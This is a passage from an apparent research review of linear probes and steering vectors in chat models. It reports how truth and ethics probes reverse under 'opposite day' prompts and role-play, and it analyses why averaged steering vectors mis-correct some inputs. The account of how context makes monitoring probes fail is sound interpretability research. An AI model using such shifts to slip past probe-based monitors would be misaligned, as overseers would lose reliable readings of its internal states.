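Here $\phi$ is the probe's score, and $a_i^+$ and $a_i^-$ are the correct and incorrect answers to question $q_i$. A negative margin means the probe scores incorrect answers higher than correct ones.

In the first test, the researchers told the model it was "opposite day" and gave two examples of reversed answers. The margin became negative for both a probe of factual truth and a probe of ethical answers. These probes may have been detecting which answer the model was about to give, so for later tests the researchers added opposite-day examples to the truth probe's training data.

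The new truth probe still failed in longer conversations. After a conversation about the model's own consciousness, or a role-play in which the model claimed spiritual powers, the margin became negative for questions on those topics but stayed roughly the same for general science questions. The model's answers changed in a similar way. In the conversation about consciousness, its accuracy fell from 86.4% to 36.4% on related questions and from 99.0% to 95.0% on general questions.

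The flips seem to depend on the role the model is playing. When it played both sides of an argument about consciousness, the probe's readings switched back and forth with the speaker. Stories presented as fiction had much less effect. The changes were weaker in the 12B version of the model and almost absent in the 4B version, so tests on small models may miss them.

Lampinen and colleagues did not test toxicity. Their closest result is for ethics, and they report it only for opposite day. A "toxic" direction in a chat model might flip in the same way when the model plays an abusive character, if the direction partly represents what the current speaker would avoid saying. There is less reason to expect a flip if the direction mostly represents swear words.

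Suppose that in context $c$ toxic and harmless texts differ by a vector $u(c)$, and that a probe reads along a fixed unit vector $d$. The separation it measures is

$$d \cdot u(c) = \lVert u(c) \rVert \cos\theta(c)$$

where $\theta(c)$ is the angle between the two vectors. A rotation of 60° halves the separation, and a rotation of more than 90° reverses it. The separation also shrinks if $u(c)$ gets shorter without rotating. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) measures both the angle and the relative length for true and false statements, with and without added context, in four models. Repeating this for toxicity would show which of the two changes occurs. The test sentences should be ones whose label stays the same in every conversation, such as explicit threats and plain weather reports.

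A reversed direction would be a serious problem for steering, because subtracting $d$ would then push the model towards toxic text. Lampinen and colleagues found that steering along a direction could have opposite effects at different points in some conversations. However, they applied the vectors before the model answered, whereas they had trained their main probes on the answers, so this experiment doesn't show that the flips they measured caused the changes in behaviour.

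### One average for several groups

A single steering vector is an average over its training examples, so it can hide groups that need different corrections. Suppose that 80% of toxic inputs become harmless when we add $u$, and the other 20% when we subtract it. The average correction is $0.8u - 0.2u = 0.6u$. Adding it makes the first group less toxic and the second more toxic, but the average toxicity score still falls.

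Groups of inputs can also need unrelated corrections. If half of the inputs need a vector $a$ and half need a perpendicular vector $b$, the average is $(a + b)/2$. Adding this average gives every input half of the correction it needs and half of one it doesn't need. Doubling the strength supplies the full correction but also doubles the unneeded one, which may be one reason why strong steering damages text.

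Input-specific steering can solve both problems if it correctly identifies which group an input belongs to. It can also handle some nonlinear codes, such as the product of two features, by pushing asserted abuse and rejected praise in opposite directions. However, a vector computed from fewer examples is noisier. The random error of an average over $k$ examples is proportional to $1/\sqrt{k}$, so it is four times as large with 64 examples as with 1,024. This may be why local steering in *CausalDetox* worked best with the largest neighbourhood and had no consistent advantage over a single vector.

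Similar examples may still come from the wrong group. A sincere sentence and a sarcastic one, for example, may be nearest neighbours because they are about the same topic. If the scorer treats all swearing as toxic, the local vectors will also remove swearing that isn't toxic.

Input-specific steering also cannot recover information that the model never receives, such as whether the author of a reclaimed slur belongs to the group it refers to. Changes during a conversation are easier to address in principle. If the stored examples are all isolated sentences, they don't show how the model encodes an insult ten turns into a role-play. Researchers would have to record matched toxic and harmless replies at that point in similar conversations and compute the vector from those.
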